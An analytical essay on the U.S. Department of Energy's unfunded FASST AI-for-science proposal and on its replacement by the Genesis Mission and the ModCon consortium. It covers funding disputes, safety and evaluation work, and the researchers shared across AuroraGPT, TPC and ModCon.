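Data is the best of the three. Companies can't simply collect classified records or the raw output of DOE's experiments, and Kaushik told the committee that companies often lack both the data and the short-term incentive to build tools for public problems. But "thousands of times more" data refers to raw data. Stevens's target for usable training material was smaller but still large, at about 67 times what he thought GPT-4 had used. The laboratories could also use their data to adapt an existing model, as FASST's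 own plan for applications proposed. AuroraGPT hasn't yet settled whether training from scratch on scientific data works better.

The argument from trust is weaker. Helena Fu, who ran DOE's office for emerging technologies, told senators that FASST meant training on scientific data of known origin, not on the internet or on "human-generated data". But FASST's diagram includes news, media, law and general text, and Argonne's version of the diagram for AuroraGPT lists two collections of web pages, Common Crawl and C4. The laboratories could keep a full record of the data they used, but so can anyone who trains an open model on published datasets.

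Security is a strong reason to run models on DOE's own machines and, for secret work, to adapt them there. But DOE can do that without training every model from scratch, as Argonne's inference service shows.

Cost and staffing are harder problems. In a separate essay, *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood argued that governments can't solve their shortage of AI experts by "cutting a bigger check". They would also need a compelling mission and a workplace that supports the best people. The essay is about a Vanderbilt University proposal for the government to build its own AI systems at every level, from chips to applications, not FASST. Lockwood praised DOE's supercomputing programmes for working with industry instead of trying to own everything. FASST would have continued that approach, so his objection to government ownership at every level doesn't apply to it.

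Gleason said that Oak Ridge loses many people to industry, and Fu acknowledged that companies pay "quite a lot more". Both said that those who stay do so for the mission. That motivation may be enough to keep a research group together, but FASST needed 2,000 full-time staff. Divided among a dozen models a year, that is fewer than 170 people per model, even if none of them prepared data or built applications. Stevens's slides list 327 people on the Llama 3 team. Shared tools and narrower models would have helped, but the plan still looks understaffed by Stevens's own standard for a leading AI group.

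FASST's main advocates also had something to gain. The laboratories would have hosted every research centre, and the computer makers could have sold them the machines. Their support is therefore weak evidence that FASST was the best use of $12 billion. Their arguments may still be right, and the people who know most about scientific computing usually work for a laboratory or a computer maker.

Self-interest matters more for the claim that DOE would be a neutral judge of AI risk. Stevens expected the laboratories to be "a primary developer" of models for science and national security, often in partnership with companies, so DOE would have been assessing its partners' products and perhaps its own. But DOE has no commercial chatbot to protect, and it knows things about nuclear weapons that companies can't. Fu said that DOE's nuclear-weapons agency was already testing both open and proprietary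 models. Stevens argued that regulators need expertise independent of the companies they regulate, and building models is one way to gain it. However, that testing began before FASST had any money, so it didn't depend on DOE training a dozen models a year.

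## Shared leaders and the programme that replaced FASST

FASST never received dedicated funding. The Department of Energy AI Act, which by then no longer specified an amount of funding, expired with the old Congress in January 2025. Manchin left the Senate at the same time, and the Trump administration took office on January 20. Slides promoting FASST were still circulating at Brookhaven that February, so DOE seems to have let the programme lapse rather than cancel it. Lockwood, whose notes on FASST had given no schedule "because it is not funded", later added that the Genesis Mission had replaced it.

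President Trump launched Genesis by executive order on November 24, 2025. DOE leads the programme, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Its director is Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, who used to run research at IBM, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*. Stevens seems to have helped design Genesis too. The announcement of a February 2026 online talk, *Decoding the Genesis Mission*, called him "a key architect" of the programme, and AIP had described his role in FASST in similar terms.

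### What Genesis kept and what it dropped

Gil explains the purpose in nearly the same words Turk used for FASST. Gil told the House Science Committee that better data would take AI beyond language and code to "physics and chemistry and engineering" (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

Data preparation is still the starting point, but DOE's Genesis staff now measure it by catalogues and documentation, whereas Stevens had set a target in tokens. By April 2026 they had linked eight catalogues holding petabytes of data. They want every dataset to have a "data card" that records where it came from and how people may use it. This approach takes longer to lead to a training run, but it deals with the problem that Stevens and Gleason had both warned about.

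The plan for computing changed more. Under FASST, DOE would have bought machines dedicated to AI. Genesis instead relies on partnerships with AMD for a system called Lux at Oak Ridge, and with NVIDIA and Oracle for two at Argonne called Equinox and Solstice. Lockwood puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 GPUs each and calls both modest. The executive order directs the energy secretary to identify computing already available from DOE and companies, rather than to buy more. According to Tech Policy Press, Gil has complained about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, so DOE evidently doesn't think the partnerships are enough.

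The order still calls for scientific foundation models, and DOE began with 14 "seed" teams in fields such as fusion, combustion and the power grid. That number is close to the dozen models a year in Stevens's plan. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* lists 13 of the 14 as having Argonne members. But many of the teams want something smaller than a foundation model. In an early survey, their most common research need was surrogates, fast models that stand in for slow simulations.

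Safety work under Genesis is narrower than FASST's backers wanted. They had wanted DOE to look for dangerous abilities in AI systems and to assess other organisations' models as a neutral party. The Genesis safety group mostly checks whether the laboratories' own models are reliable and hard to attack. DOE's nuclear-weapons agency handles the security side of Genesis separately and may be doing some of the broader work. Still, DOE would now find it harder to present itself as neutral, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are official partners in Genesis.

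Genesis also has no equivalent of the eight research centres that the bill would have written into law, or of its five-year budget.

### Where the money came from

The executive order committed no funding. On December 10, 2025, DOE announced $320 million for AI in science, including $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which Argonne leads, and $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for data, models and computing.

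A budget law passed in July 2025, four months before the order, probably paid for both. It gave DOE $150 million to work toward "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, mainly by cleaning up scientific data, and Argonne describes ModCon's purpose in the same terms. The two awards total well under that amount. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said the law had funded some of the December awards, though Zhang didn't report which ones. DOE numbered the ModCon competition LAB 25-3560, which suggests it belonged to the fiscal year that ended in September, before Genesis existed.

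The $150 million was the first substantial money for anything like FASST, but it was only one sixteenth of what the original Senate bill would have authorised for a single year. ModCon's whole award equals the minimum annual funding that the bill would have given one research centre.

Lockwood argues that Genesis has mostly relabelled, or "recolored", existing research money. The December package included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment. In March 2026 DOE announced another $293 million for research teams. Lockwood believes DOE took this money from its offices' research budgets and then made those offices compete to get it back.

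DOE disputes at least part of this. Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He had also spent months asking Congress for more money, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Lockwood is largely right about the December package. Zhang also found that it appeared to mix new projects with older plans, some of which DOE had opened to applicants in 2024. But the criticism is too strong for ModCon and the American Science Cloud if, as seems likely, the July law funded them, because that money was new to DOE even though Congress had approved it before the Genesis announcement.

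The March call is harder to judge. Six DOE offices sponsor it, each backing topics in its own field. This would be expected if the money came out of their budgets, but it is also a normal way to run a joint programme. The important question is whether those offices cut other research to pay for it, which can't be determined from the call alone.

The wider budget gives critics some reason for concern. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in research, while the White House's science adviser said total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The same month, the Department of Energy announced over $800 million in commitments from its Genesis partners. That figure combines direct funding with computing credits, access to models and staff expertise, so it isn't comparable to a budget.

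### What ModCon does

Stevens is ModCon's director and the principal investigator on its award. The deputy director, Court Corley, comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a presentation from April 2026, describes four core teams that provide services to the Genesis model teams:

- The data team sets standards for describing datasets, registers them in a common catalogue and assigns a contact to each model team.
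- The workflow team studies how scientists at the laboratories already use AI. It had collected 144 examples by April and was turning them into guides, along with a leaderboard of how well different models do on scientific tasks.
- The partnership team writes standard agreements, so that a company and a laboratory can share data or software without negotiating from scratch.
- The baseline research team builds common software. It has separate groups for data preparation, AI agents, multimodal models, self-improving models, evaluation, and safety and security.

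"Self-improving" here means that ModCon's software, APEIRON, compares a scientific model's predictions with new measurements and starts further training when the two diverge. This is a more modest sense than the term has in debates about AI that designs its own successors. By April, the software could connect to scientists' models, but its developers were still working on large-scale use.

The safety group has also built a set of AI agents. One examines a team's code, model weights and training method and compiles a structured file on the model. Others use the file to estimate how uncertain the model's answers are, look for weaknesses attackers could exploit, and help explain its behaviour. A team can run the agents on a laptop or automatically during software development.

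The evaluation group is developing tests of whether a model's results are reproducible and scientifically valid, including for data other than text. Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads it, and Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest leads the safety group, so neither group is an extension of AuroraGPT's evaluation team. However, the workflow team's leaderboard uses SciCode, which is also part of AuroraGPT's EAIRA tests.

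ModCon relies heavily on models developed elsewhere. Its data-preparation tool works with commercial coding assistants such as Claude and Codex, and its library of scientific "skills" was written for Claude Code, although other tools can use the format. In one test on 2,048 of Aurora's nodes, the agent group used Meta's Llama 3.3 and processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes. ModCon is developing a multimodal model, PRISM, but the April presentation doesn't mention AuroraGPT.

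The case for public research has changed accordingly. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* states that ModCon's purpose is to do work that "the commercial market is unlikely to supply" with enough breadth, openness and assurance. Stevens made the same argument earlier, but the examples are now mostly specialised models, scientific data, independent evaluation and agents that don't depend on one company. This position is more defensible than FASST's because it doesn't require the laboratories to match commercial developers at general-purpose models.

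### The people in common

The table lists documented posts and, for FASST, public advocacy or presentations. The AuroraGPT roles come from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's December 2025 list, and the ModCon roles date from April 2026.

| Person | AuroraGPT | TPC | FASST | ModCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick Stevens | Project and planning lead | Executive committee member | Architect and advocate | Director and principal investigator |
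| Charlie Catlett | Communications co-lead | Executive director | | Partnership contact for six model teams |
| Franck Cappello | Evaluation co-lead | | Presented it in September 2024 | Workflow team co-lead |
| Ian Foster | Data co-lead, planning | | | Agent group lead |
| Sandeep Madireddy | Evaluation co-lead | | | Multimodal group lead |
| Robert Underwood | Data co-lead | | | Extended lead, workflow team |
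| Rinku Gupta | Planning, project manager | | | Extended lead, workflow team |
| Rajeev Thakur | Inference lead | | | Data team member |

All eight have posts in both AuroraGPT and ModCon, but only Stevens has an entry in every column. The strongest personal link is therefore between the two Argonne-led projects. Of the eight, only Stevens and Catlett also have formal posts in TPC, though the consortium featured Cappello in a 2025 conference session for "key TPC leaders", without a more specific title.

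The evidence linking Cappello to FASST is also thin. *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology (FASST) initiative* (Cappello, 2024) is a 30-minute talk given at a data science conference the day before the Senate hearing on advanced computing. It explained the programme to other researchers, which falls short of lobbying for it.

At least nine of the 18 people on the AuroraGPT list also work on ModCon, including Fangfang Xia from the planning group. The leaders of pre-training and post-training are not on ModCon's team lists. Their absence fits the change in priorities, since ModCon needs specialists in data, evaluation and agents more than people who train language models from scratch. ModCon also draws many of its leaders from other laboratories, including Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest, so it is not simply AuroraGPT renamed.

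### Three different consortia

ModCon is separate from TPC, which continued after ModCon began. Lockwood's notes on Genesis list ModCon with the comment "fka Trillion Parameter Consortium?" ("fka" means "formerly known as"). The confusion is understandable, because Stevens helps to lead both and Argonne is central to each. ModCon is a DOE project with an award, a director and assigned tasks, and its core teams come from DOE's laboratories. TPC is a voluntary network with members in Europe, Asia and Australia, and it has no known DOE award of its own.

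On February 9, 2026, DOE launched a third body with an easily confused name, the Genesis Mission Consortium, to connect the government with companies and universities. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes working groups on models, data, computing and robotics, which sound much like TPC's. But the consortium's main job is to arrange partnerships and help members respond to DOE's funding calls. TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for DOE, runs the consortium.

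DOE signed initial agreements with 26 partners for this consortium. Nine of the 22 partners named in ModCon's presentation also belong to TPC, including NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on TPC's 2026 membership list. The overlap shows that the same companies want to work with the laboratories, but a company can join either body without joining the other.

TPC's 2026 conference, held in Baltimore from May 31 to June 3, best shows its current link to DOE. TPC listed three DOE laboratories (Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge) and RIKEN as institutional sponsors. ALCF's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) put TPC's active participants at over 800, compared with the 2,000 that TPC counts in total.

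Gil was the main keynote speaker. Argonne National Laboratory gave the title of his opening address as "Reshaping Discovery: AI, the Genesis Mission, and a New Era for Science". Potomac Officers Club, citing the trade publication HPCwire, reported that Gil stressed the importance of international cooperation to Genesis in the speech. The same month, DOE announced a $1 billion research partnership with Japan, its first international agreement under Genesis. There is no sign that TPC helped negotiate it.

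Other sessions linked the two efforts more closely. Stevens gave a keynote on AI agents and Genesis, and was due to moderate a panel on international collaboration with leaders from DOE, the US National Science Foundation and RIKEN. Underwood was listed for a session called "Best Practices for Scientific Workflows", which is also the name of the ModCon team he helps to lead. Another Argonne researcher was listed for a session on the Genesis power-grid team. ModCon's staff thus use TPC much as AuroraGPT's did, to present their work to laboratories and companies outside DOE.
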